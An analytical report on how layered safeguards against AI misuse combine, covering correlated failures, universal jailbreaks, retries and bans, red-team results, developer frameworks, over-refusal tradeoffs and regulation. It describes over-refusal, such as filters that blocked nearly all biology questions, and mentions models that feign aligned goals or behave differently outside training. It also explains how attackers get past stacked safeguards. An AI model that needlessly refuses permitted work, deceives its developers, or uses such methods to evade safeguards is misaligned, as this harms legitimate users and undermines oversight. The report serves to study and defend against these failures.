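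The clearest evidence that attackers use such alternatives comes from the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported on November 24, 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The center found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not otherwise new, and it judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

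Attackers may have chosen open models because they are cheap and not because a closed model refused them, so the report does not measure how many people switched because of safeguards. But some people pay for illicit, resold access to closed models, which they would not do if open models met all their needs. The safeguards on closed models, including identity checks and bans, therefore still seem to hinder attackers somewhat. This makes little difference to victims of the common attacks the center describes, who would gain more from installing updates promptly, but it could matter a lot for an attack that only the best models can support.

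### Incidents that nobody records

The known cases are a poor sample of all cases. In their threat reports, developers cover only the people they catch. Suppose that two developers each have 100 malicious groups among their users. One monitors well and catches 60, while the other catches 5. A reader who compared their reports would conclude that the first developer had 12 times as many malicious groups. The groups that get caught may also be unusual, since a campaign that sends thousands of requests is easier to notice than a patient expert who asks one question a week.

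People who download a model and run it on their own computers do not appear in any developer's report. Government agencies and security companies may see the resulting attacks, but victims often cannot tell which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. Incident reports therefore probably overstate the share of AI misuse that happens on closed, monitored systems.

Lawsuits almost always involve deaths or severe injuries. They also require someone who can obtain the conversations and is willing to go to court. Teenagers who followed bad dieting advice and recovered will rarely sue, and neither will people who called a helpline because ChatGPT suggested it. So the cases don't show how often chatbots do minor harm or how often their safeguards help.

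Even the deaths are hard to interpret, because thirty-three lawsuits are compatible with ChatGPT either raising or lowering the suicide rate. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's billion users had the same rate, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect. Raising or lowering that rate by 1% would change the number of deaths by 900 a year.

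The Grok episode is better documented because the images were public. Three separate organizations counted them, and their estimates broadly agree even though they used different definitions. Outsiders could no longer count the images once users moved to the private app.

Developers could reduce the uncertainty about attackers by testing their own monitoring. If a company hired testers to run 50 mock campaigns and its monitoring caught 20, the monitoring would have a detection rate of 40%. If the company had also banned 40 real groups, it could estimate that about 100 had been active. The estimate would be too low if real attackers hide better than the testers, and it would leave out everyone who had switched to a downloaded model.

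## Counting several partial safeguards together

Chatbots usually have several safeguards, or layers, against harmful requests, so that if one fails, another can still prevent harm. Engineers call this defense in depth. The layers' combined protection depends on how often they fail on the same request, which nobody can calculate from their individual failure rates alone.

### When misses multiply

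Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent, so a request that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 get past the first layer, 10 of those get past the second, and 1 gets past the third, so the combined miss rate is 0.1%.

Now suppose 5% of attackers have a technique that defeats all three layers. They always get through, and the other 95% still get through 0.1% of the time. The overall miss rate is 5% + (95% × 0.1%), or about 5.1%, which is roughly fifty times the original 0.1%. Adding seven more layers that the technique also defeats would lower it only to 5.0%.

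This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or technique defeats several safeguards at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme example. If ten layers each fail 10% of the time, independently, they all fail at once one time in 10 billion. If they always fail at the same moments, they all fail 10% of the time, and a single layer with a 1% failure rate would be ten times safer than all ten combined.

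Most real layers are somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. For two layers that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% when *ρ* is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the benefit of the second layer.

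### Why each user group needs its own sum

Safeguards can fail nearly independently when the failures are accidental. For example, a model might give the wrong dose because it misread the question, and a filter might miss the mistake because the reply is worded unusually, without either error making the other more likely.

An attacker can make the same layers fail together by searching for an attempt that gets past all of them. If three independent layers together miss 0.1% of attempts, someone who makes 1,000 different attempts has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. They can then reuse it, and all three layers will fail every time, even though the layers themselves haven't changed.

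The table shows how much this matters, using invented figures for the share of harmful cases that defeat all three layers at once. Each layer independently misses 10% of the remaining cases.

| Group | Cases that defeat every layer | Missed by one layer alone | Missed by all three | Misses prevented by the two extra layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.2% | 98% |
| Vulnerable users | 2% | 11.8% | 2.1% | 82% |
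| Casual misusers | 5% | 14.5% | 5.1% | 65% |
| Determined attackers | 80% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 2% |

The layers miss more cases among vulnerable users than among ordinary users because every layer may fail to detect distress that someone expresses indirectly or over many weeks. If 99% of the cases in a test came from ordinary users and 1% from determined attackers, the layers would miss about 1% overall, which is five times too high for the ordinary users and 80 times too low for the attackers.

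Even without an attacker, layers that work in similar ways tend to miss the same things. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a company's database. Of 1,119 proposed actions, 560 were dangerous enough to block. A set of fixed rules that looked for text patterns missed 13.4% of these, and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Used together, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But two AI judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% when used together, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

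Using judges from different companies helped little. Part of the overlap arises because some cases are hard for any judge, but Yang could not determine how much. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%.

The good result for rules plus a judge may not hold elsewhere. It rests on only seven joint misses, and Yang stresses that it does not prove the two fail independently. The rules and the judges shared many misses on another team's collection of risky commands. Also, nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

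### What one more layer adds

A layer's marginal value is the harm it stops that the other layers would not, minus the harm from any extra over-refusal.

The protection a new layer adds can differ greatly from its own score. Suppose the existing layers miss 50 of 1,000 harmful requests. A new filter that catches 950 of the 1,000 adds nothing if it misses the same 50. A filter that catches only 40 of the 1,000 cuts the number that get through by 80% if all 40 are among those the other layers miss.

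In Yang's results, a safeguard's accuracy alone did not reliably indicate how much it would add to other safeguards. The rules and a fourth AI judge were about equally accurate alone, missing 13.9% and 13.3% of dangerous actions when a referral to a human counted as a miss. But when Yang added each of them to three other judges, the rules caught an average of 21.5 actions that the three had missed, while the fourth judge caught an average of 5.5. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but the combined system caught no more actions because the judges already caught those. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, but for each group of three judges, it caught two or three actions that the group had missed.

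OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives figures for a similar calculation on its biological and cyber monitors. The table shows the share of harmful test cases that the monitors caught from the user's request, from the model's reply, and overall. The last column shows the overall share they would have caught if the two checks were independent of each other.

| Field | From the request | From the reply | Overall | If independent |
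|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

In both cyber and biology, the request and reply monitors together missed about four times as many cases as they would if their misses were independent. If the reported "overall" rate counts cases caught by either monitor, checking requests as well as replies raised the catch rate by only 0.8 percentage points in cyber, compared with 5.1 in biology. The test used difficult cases, not ordinary traffic.

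A layer that adds little while the others work can still be worth keeping as a backup. If the check on replies failed, the check on cyber requests would still catch about three quarters of these cases. The developer has to decide whether that backup is worth the cost and the extra refusals.

### Projects that need many steps

Miss rates also multiply across the steps of a harmful project, so a safeguard that blocks only one request in ten can stop almost every long project. If a project needs 50 separate successes and each has a 90% chance, only 0.5% of projects finish (0.9⁵⁰). If the safeguard blocks two requests in ten, only about 1 project in 70,000 finishes.

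A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the attacker no longer faces 50 separate obstacles. If 5% of attackers have a jailbreak that always works, about 5.5% of projects finish instead of 0.5%.

For similar reasons, OpenAI focuses on universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. An attacker who gets one dangerous answer may still have dozens of steps left. In biology, the company is "less concerned about a single model response bypassing one defensive layer", and in cybersecurity it worries less about jailbreaks that work for only one task.

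OpenAI argues that if every turn needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would increase "exponentially". That is true only if a failure ends the project or sends the attacker back to the start. An attacker who can retry each failed step needs about 56 tries on average to complete all 50 steps, and will eventually finish.

Bans after failed attempts can restore much of the protection. The table shows how many projects finish when each failed attempt carries some chance of a permanent ban.

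| Chance of a ban after each failed try | Projects that finish |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 100% | 0.5% |

These figures hold only if the attacker can't come back. An attacker who opens a new account keeps the answers from the old one and can continue from there. Even if every failure led to a ban, that attacker would need only five or six replacement accounts on average. The ban is then worth roughly the cost and risk of getting those accounts, so identity checks can make it much more valuable.

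The calculation also counts only the steps for which the attacker needs the model. If 47 of the 50 are easy to complete with a search engine, the safeguard affects only three steps, and 73% of projects finish even if a single failure ends the project. The successes must also be independent. An average of 90% could instead mean that nine in ten attackers succeed at every step and the tenth always fails, in which case 90% of projects finish.

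OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers and later account reviews to "decorrelate" the safeguards, so that they are less likely to fail from a common cause. Separate training should help if an input that fools the model doesn't also fool the classifiers. But Yang's AI judges, which came from different companies, were also trained separately, and they still missed many of the same actions.

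One of OpenAI's tests shows how much a second safeguard can add after the first has failed. OpenAI tried the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak defeated the model's refusals with almost no loss of capability. With blocking on, the success rate under the jailbreak was 10.0%, and it fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. That 0% applies to one known attack, and the UK AI Security Institute found others that worked.

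### Holding out against many attackers

A stack of layers that stops nearly every attacker may still let one through if there are enough of them. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, examines this problem for cyberattacks. If each of *n* independent layers fails with probability *p*, and there are *N* independent attacks, then:

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

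With three layers that each fail 10% of the time, 1,000 attacks have a 63% chance of producing at least one breach. Six such layers reduce that chance to 0.1%. Each extra layer offsets a tenfold increase in attacks. Weaker layers can work too, if there are enough of them. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach by five attackers at 0.1%. About 16 more layers would keep the chance at 0.1% against five million attackers.

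Lohn also models attackers who learn, which makes them harder to stop. They break one defense at a time and never have to break it again. Every defense eventually fails, but each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice the attacker, remove them and repair the damage. The main example has 15 defenses, each of which takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each failed attempt. Lohn calculates that 100,000 such attackers would have less than a 5% chance of producing even one breach.

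That result is too optimistic because it assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts. The model implies that this number is random, so some attackers will be lucky and break each defense quickly. An attacker has a 51% chance of breaking through any one defense before the defender notices. About 1 attacker in 22,000 would therefore get past all 15 defenses. That is four or five of the 100,000, so at least one breach is almost certain. With 22 defenses, the chance of a breach would be about 4%. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since a moderate number of extra layers can make up for a huge increase in attackers.

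The example also shows why monitoring matters so much for partial safeguards. Without detection, every attacker who kept trying would get past all 15 defenses after about 300 attempts.

Both calculations assume that the layers share no weakness and that attackers don't share what they learn. If 1 in 1,000 of the 100,000 attackers had a technique that defeated every layer, 100 would get through no matter how many layers the defender added. When testers have attacked layered AI safeguards one layer at a time, the safeguards have proved weaker than they would be if their layers failed independently.

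### Choosing methods that fail in different ways

If shared weaknesses matter this much, developers should look for safeguards that fail under different conditions. Dung and Mai attempt this for alignment methods, which are ways of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. They check seven methods against seven conditions that might make a method fail. They focus on catastrophes caused by highly capable AI systems, but their approach would also work for safeguards against misuse.

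Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization (in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model) all require few extra resources and fit easily into current training. They also have nearly the same weaknesses, since five of the seven conditions threaten all three. For example, a model might learn early on to pretend to share its developers' goals, or judging an answer might be no easier than producing it.

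Other pairs share fewer weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, who may notice a deception that training on feedback would miss. Representation engineering finds and adjusts a model's internal signals for concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that the only clear threat to both methods is that a model may behave well in training but dangerously in new situations. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

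Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they base it on argument, not measured failures. They also don't say how likely each condition is. Two methods that share five very unlikely weaknesses could be safer together than two that share one likely weakness.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared two complementary safeguards for open-weight models. The first was filtering, which removes text about biology that could help with weapons before a model is trained. The second was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a harmful subject. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous biology.

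| Safeguard | Attacker trains the model further | Attacker supplies the missing information | Attacker does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Largely held | Failed | Failed |
| Circuit breaking | Failed | Largely held | Failed |
| Both safeguards | Largely held | Largely held | Failed |

Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training, more than ten times as many as earlier methods, with no visible loss of other abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it. Circuit breaking made such information much harder to use, although further training soon undid it, even on harmless text. Each safeguard therefore added a lot of protection against the attack that defeated the other.

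Neither helped against an attacker who combined the two approaches. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the information gains less from having a model read it to them, so this failure may cause less harm than it appears from the table. The models were also small, and a more capable one might work out some of the missing knowledge.

### Rules for counting

A developer who reports the combined value of several safeguards should state which users the figure describes. The claim "Our safeguards stop 99.9% of harmful requests" could be true of accidental requests and badly wrong for determined attackers. The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters, since the safeguards may all hold on the first try and fail together on the thousandth.

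The developer should then test the layers together. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna, an open model from 2023, and attacked them with 100 harmful requests. One safeguard, a separate model that classifies requests and replies, provided nearly all the protection, so they also tested the other six without it. From separate attacks on each of the six, they estimated that 47% of attacks would get past all six together. When they attacked the combined six, 57% did. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five lowered the rate by 8 percentage points instead of the estimated 18. Part of the gap probably arises because an attack can fail by chance, and the estimate counted a request as blocked if the attack on any one layer had failed.

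Over-refusal also needs to be tested with the safeguards combined. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless requests, at least one safeguard caused a refusal on 60 of them. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that had not been refused under any single safeguard. Some of the safeguards changed how the model responded, and together they made it more cautious than any one did alone.

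Each stopped request should be counted only once, even if several layers would stop it. If refusal training stops 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and a filter stops 800, of which 750 are the same, together they stop 950. A developer can credit refusal training with 900 and the filter with 50, or the filter with 800 and refusal training with 150, but can't add 900 and 800 to claim 1,700. Because the split depends on which layer is counted first, the report should state the order.

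Double counting can be hard to notice. In the Vicuna experiment, multiplying the attack success rates for the six safeguards predicts that only about 14% of attacks get past all six. But the researchers tested each safeguard with the model behind it, and 26% of attacks failed even on the unprotected model. Multiplying the six rates therefore counts the model's own resistance six times. Counting it once gives a little over 60%, much closer to the measured 57%.

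An alert should count as a stop only if someone acts on it. One of Yang's judges, which often referred dangerous actions to a human, missed 1.4% of them if every referral led to a block, but 9.8% if nobody responded. The alleged flags in the Raine case show how much this difference can matter.

Finally, developers should retest the whole set after any change to a layer, the model or the known attacks. Yang found that one version of an AI judge missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions, while a newer version missed 95 but raised far fewer false alarms. Another judge's provider answered 50 of 112 batches of requests with a different version from the one Yang asked for, usually without warning. New attacks can have as large an effect as new models. The classifier that protected Vicuna so well let through 3% of attacks of one kind and 19% of another.

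## How developers, evaluators and regulators weigh the two measures

Before releasing a model, developers judge failures in ordinary use and failures under skilled attack by separate standards, rather than combining them into one total. They rarely publish the score at which a model would fail either standard.

### Two standards at OpenAI

For everyday content such as harassment, OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol by its scores on hard cases and by forecasts of how often it would break the rules in real use. When the forecast for sexual content was about 40% higher than for GPT-5.5, OpenAI called the increase notable but concluded that the absolute rate was still low and met its "safety bar". OpenAI didn't define that bar with a number, so outsiders can't tell whether a rate twice as high would have delayed the release.

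For biological, chemical and cyber risks, OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation after reading a report, parts of which OpenAI keeps secret because they could help attackers. OpenAI assumes that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it tries to make them slow and expensive to find instead of requiring every attack to fail. Under this standard, it could release GPT-5.6 even though the UK AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing.

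That reasoning fits the expected-harm calculation, in which a safeguard that experts eventually defeat can still prevent a lot of harm. But OpenAI describes the attackers it worries about without estimating how many there are or how much damage they would do.

OpenAI also argued that broad access to GPT-5.6 would help defenders more than attackers, because the model was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them. That argument was weaker two months later for GPT-6 Astra, which can develop new attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical", the highest cyber level in its risk framework. OpenAI released it broadly with stronger protections, so the case for release now depends more on those protections working.

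One of the new protections fits the calculation well. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If 1% of users are flagged and they include half of all attackers, a flagged user is about 99 times as likely to be an attacker as anyone else. Strict refusals therefore stop far more attackers per legitimate user inconvenienced in this group than they would among other users. OpenAI's trusted access programs apply the same idea in reverse by giving verified security and biology professionals more help.

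### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to the company's usage rules and research. Its recommendations for the whole industry require safeguards to withstand stronger attackers as the danger grows.

| What the AI system could do | Users the safeguards should stop |
|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams |
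| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-funded and well-staffed groups |
| Automate the work of top research teams | Any team, including those backed by leading states, and company insiders |

In each case, Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that the attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it sets no maximum attack success rate. For known weapons, it wants safeguards that are hard to get around "reliably" and "sustainably", so a single jailbreak would not violate this recommendation. It plans to keep its own filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained on a written set of rules. It expects to keep meeting its recommendation for known weapons but won't guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

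The first row leaves out state weapons programs, which is reasonable if they already have the relevant experts.

The policy has no row for cyberattacks, which Anthropic handles in a separate compliance framework with two levels. It placed Claude Mythos 5.1 in the lower level because the model had not shown that it could invent new forms of attack. Anthropic still judged the model capable enough to need extra filters before a general release, and sells the filtered version as Fable 5.1.

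Few subjects get such filters. For Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, and work on building leading AI models. It dealt with weaknesses in conversations about suicide mainly through the system prompt. This division makes sense because blocking a whole subject is easier to justify when one successful misuse could be catastrophic, while a person in crisis needs a good answer.

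According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy was stronger, promising to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic changed this in February 2026, arguing that a careful company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. This is the substitution argument applied to a whole company, and it has the same weakness, since every developer can use it to excuse the others. The current policy partly addresses this by requiring Anthropic's board and an independent trust to explicitly approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Anthropic also promises to say when the absolute risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small.

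### How often a jailbreak may be available

Anthropic has come closest to stating a numerical tolerance in its risk reports, which it publishes separately from its system cards. In February 2026, it repeated an earlier forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its biological and chemical filters would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

Anthropic assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so even frequent jailbreaks could leave an attacker facing long delays. Suppose a project needs help on 20 separate occasions, with laboratory work in between, and each day has an independent one in ten chance that a jailbreak is available. The attacker would wait about 10 days each time, or 200 days in total, but only about 10 days if they could ask everything in one session. Anthropic considers the longer kind of project more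 likely to succeed but says it isn't confident about this, so the safeguard's value depends heavily on an untested assumption.

The filters did better than forecast, and Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak for them since May 2025. It pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for each new one, and more than 100 researchers were active each month. However, Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks they reported. It also looks for black markets, because a researcher who could sell a jailbreak for more than the reward would have less reason to report it.

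These figures cover only traffic that passes through the filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's later disclosure that the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Many of the outside vendors that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even people with basic technical training who wanted to make a known weapon.

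Anthropic had said in its February report that exemptions from the filters applied to a few hundred people, not counting users in settings with strict controls on sensitive information. The contractors outnumbered those people by more than a hundred to one. Most of the 133 million exchanges were presumably harmless, but an attacker hired as a contractor would not have needed to defeat the filters. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since changed its risk rating for February from "very low" to "low".

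The episode shows a weakness in judging safeguards by jailbreak tests alone, since no tester working on the public product would have found this gap. It also shows the value of Anthropic's rule that each risk report must describe where practice departed from the previous report.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Simply counting jailbreaks would treat a rude joke and a working cyberattack as equal failures. In a draft framework published in 2026, Anthropic proposes grading cyber jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A tester scores four things:

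- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

The tester adds the scores to get a level, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Expected harm is a product, so adding the scores works if each point multiplies the harm by a constant factor. If that factor were ten, scores of 2 and 1 would stand for 100 and 10, and their product would be 10³, where the exponent is the total score. A jailbreak that gives no uplift is always level 0, just as a product is zero if one factor is zero. But nobody has shown that a point for being easy to find adds as much risk as a point for uplift, so the levels are better for sorting jailbreaks than for estimating harm.

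The level also depends on what else is available. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same output would be level 0.

Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is encouraging but does not rule out a level 3 jailbreak. In one outside test, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers eventually produced a complete working attack with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects less capable models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, which would make its uplift close to zero. A tester could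 check this by giving the same people the same tasks and only the weaker model.

A clean test result can also quickly become outdated. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that by January 2026 an Anthropic defense had withstood 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. The next month, the UK AI Security Institute developed a new method for attacking closed models.

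### Passing marks with and without numbers

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets no numerical standard for refusals or jailbreak resistance. The company defines levels of dangerous capability. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it relies on the judgment of its own decision makers.

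xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set the condition that its models answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. An advantage of this condition is that outsiders can check whether the models meet it. But the limit means little without specifying how many tries an attacker gets, since a 5% chance of success per try becomes a 92% chance of at least one success over 50 independent tries. The condition also did not prevent the Grok image scandal, because it did not cover requests to undress people in photos.

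A more useful threshold for attacks would state the number of tries, the attackers' skill and whether the test covers the whole system. For ordinary use, a developer could promise a maximum failure rate among conversations that show signs of a crisis. That would be better than a maximum rate across all conversations, which a company could meet by attracting more programmers, whose conversations rarely show those signs.

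### What legitimate users pay

Developers now report over-refusal alongside harmful replies, so readers can see some of the tradeoffs. OpenAI tested how its models handle biology requests when run without the monitors used in the finished product.

| Share of test replies | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, on the most dangerous requests | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Unsafe, on requests with both good and bad uses | 4.5% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
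| Needless refusal of harmless requests | 30.4% | 8.3% | 1.1% |

From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the rate of unsafe replies to the most dangerous requests rose by 1.5 percentage points, and the rate of needless refusals fell by 7.2 points. If harmless biology requests outnumber the most dangerous ones by 1,000 to 1, the change prevents 4,800 needless refusals for each extra unsafe reply. The monitors may catch most of those extra replies. Whether the trade is worthwhile still depends on how much harm one unsafe reply could do, and in biology that could be far more than 4,800 times the harm of a needless refusal.

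In Anthropic's tests with single harmful requests, the Claude.ai system prompt reduced Fable 5.1's rate of harmful replies from 5.33% to 0.47%. Needless refusals rose from zero to 0.34%. If there were 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, the prompt would cause about 70 needless refusals for each harmful reply it prevented. That seems worthwhile for requests about violence or self-harm, though perhaps not for milder subjects.

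The gain was larger in long conversations about child safety, where the share that Anthropic judged appropriate rose from 84% to 100%. Anthropic encourages companies that build apps on the model to write similar safety instructions.

These refusal rates also leave out the classifiers that cause many of the complaints. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a restricted subject, Claude's apps pass the request to a less capable Claude model and tell the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to another model. It also calls the classifiers "quite sensitive" and reports that users were already sharing examples of them reacting to harmless requests.

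Both can be true because the switches are concentrated among certain users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. A biologist could therefore have had the weaker model in nearly every session, while a novelist never noticed the filters. Anthropic's alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, which would not have helped biologists and would have kept the model from everyone else during that time.

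About two months after the launch, Anthropic narrowed the filter and reported 85% fewer biology-related switches in its tests. Users could get help with lab results and schoolwork, but Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biology and drug development. Anthropic also reduced false alarms for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, though that model still blocks more defensive work than Claude Opus 5.

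Switching to a second model harms users less than a refusal does, which justifies a stricter filter. If switching does only a tenth of the damage of a refusal and gives an attacker nothing useful, a system that should refuse at a 1% chance of harm should switch at about 0.1%. The filter could then redirect almost 1,000 legitimate requests for each harmful one before the damage to users outweighed the harm prevented. This works only if the second model is good enough for the user's task, which it may not be for someone designing a drug.

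OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The tenfold figure doesn't show how many of the extra blocks were justified. Suppose blocks rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and only 900 of the extra 9,000 stop something harmful. The other 8,100 stop legitimate requests, so the change is worthwhile if answering a harmful request is more than nine times as bad as blocking a legitimate one. That is plausible for serious cyberattacks, but outsiders can't check whether the change is worthwhile unless OpenAI publishes the share of blocks that were justified.

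### Evaluators who test ceilings and evaluators who test defaults

The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI look for the most harmful output a capable attacker can obtain. Groups such as Common Sense Media open ordinary accounts and look at what a teenager would see. A product can pass one kind of test and fail the other. A chatbot that withstands every universal jailbreak may still fail to mention a helpline, and one that gives teenagers excellent advice may seriously help a criminal who spends a few hours trying to get around its safeguards.

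Common Sense Media is also more independent of developers than the institute is. It can test a finished product without their permission, so a company can't prevent an embarrassing result. The institute needs developers to grant it access for its most informative tests. In return, the developers learn about weaknesses before criminals do and can fix some of them before release.

FAR.AI's proposal for a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which asks all developers to adopt defenses that already exist, follows from its finding that some leading models were hundreds of times cheaper to break than others. An attacker needs only the cheapest model to break that is capable enough. If one such model costs $58 to break, another $300 and two others $14,000 each, then making the strongest two ten times as expensive to break doesn't raise the attacker's cost. Bringing the weakest up to $14,000 raises that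 cost to $300, and bringing up both weaker models raises it to $14,000. A shared minimum can therefore prevent more misuse than another improvement by the best developer.

This advantage disappears if an open-weight model is equally capable, because anyone can remove its refusals cheaply. The standard is therefore most valuable for abilities that only closed models have. It would also do little for vulnerable users, who need a separate minimum standard for default behavior. That minimum could require, for example, that a safeguard for teenagers work from the first day and keep working in a long conversation.

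### Should anyone care if a model can be made to write hate?

The expected-harm sum mostly supports Mowshowitz's view that a jailbreak for hateful content matters little if such content stays rare in typical use. Someone who works hard to make a chatbot insult a minority has usually learned nothing new, could have written the insult without help, and may be the only person who reads it. Stricter filters would also hinder historians, moderators and people asking about abuse they have received.

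The best objection to relying on an average rate is that it can hide concentrated harm. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 hateful messages in a billion replies, a rate of one in a million. Little harm follows if 1,000 curious people each produce one in private, but the harm is severe if one person produces them all and sends them to a classmate from invented accounts. A jailbreak can also spread from a few people into typical use. The Grok episode showed how quickly demand can grow once people see an example.

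Mowshowitz is still right about the main measure. The reply is a reason to look for accounts that produce hateful messages in bulk and to act quickly when a jailbreak becomes popular.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and large-scale harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the Code agree to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Code's examples of such pressure include jailbreaks and further training of the model. Developers must also leave a safety margin in case someone gets around the safeguards.

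The Code makes the worst-case ceiling a legal concern, but "sufficiently" leaves the same gap as in OpenAI's framework. A developer has to justify its choice to the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code covers ordinary failures mainly through incident reports. A signatory that learns its model may have contributed to someone's death must report this within days, whether or not anyone used a jailbreak.

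California has separate laws for the two measures. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The state's companion chatbot law requires operators to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to remind known minors to take breaks. A company could comply fully with one law and still do badly on what the other covers.

US consumer protection law focuses first on what happens to customers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from both companies on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it doesn't need a law specific to AI.

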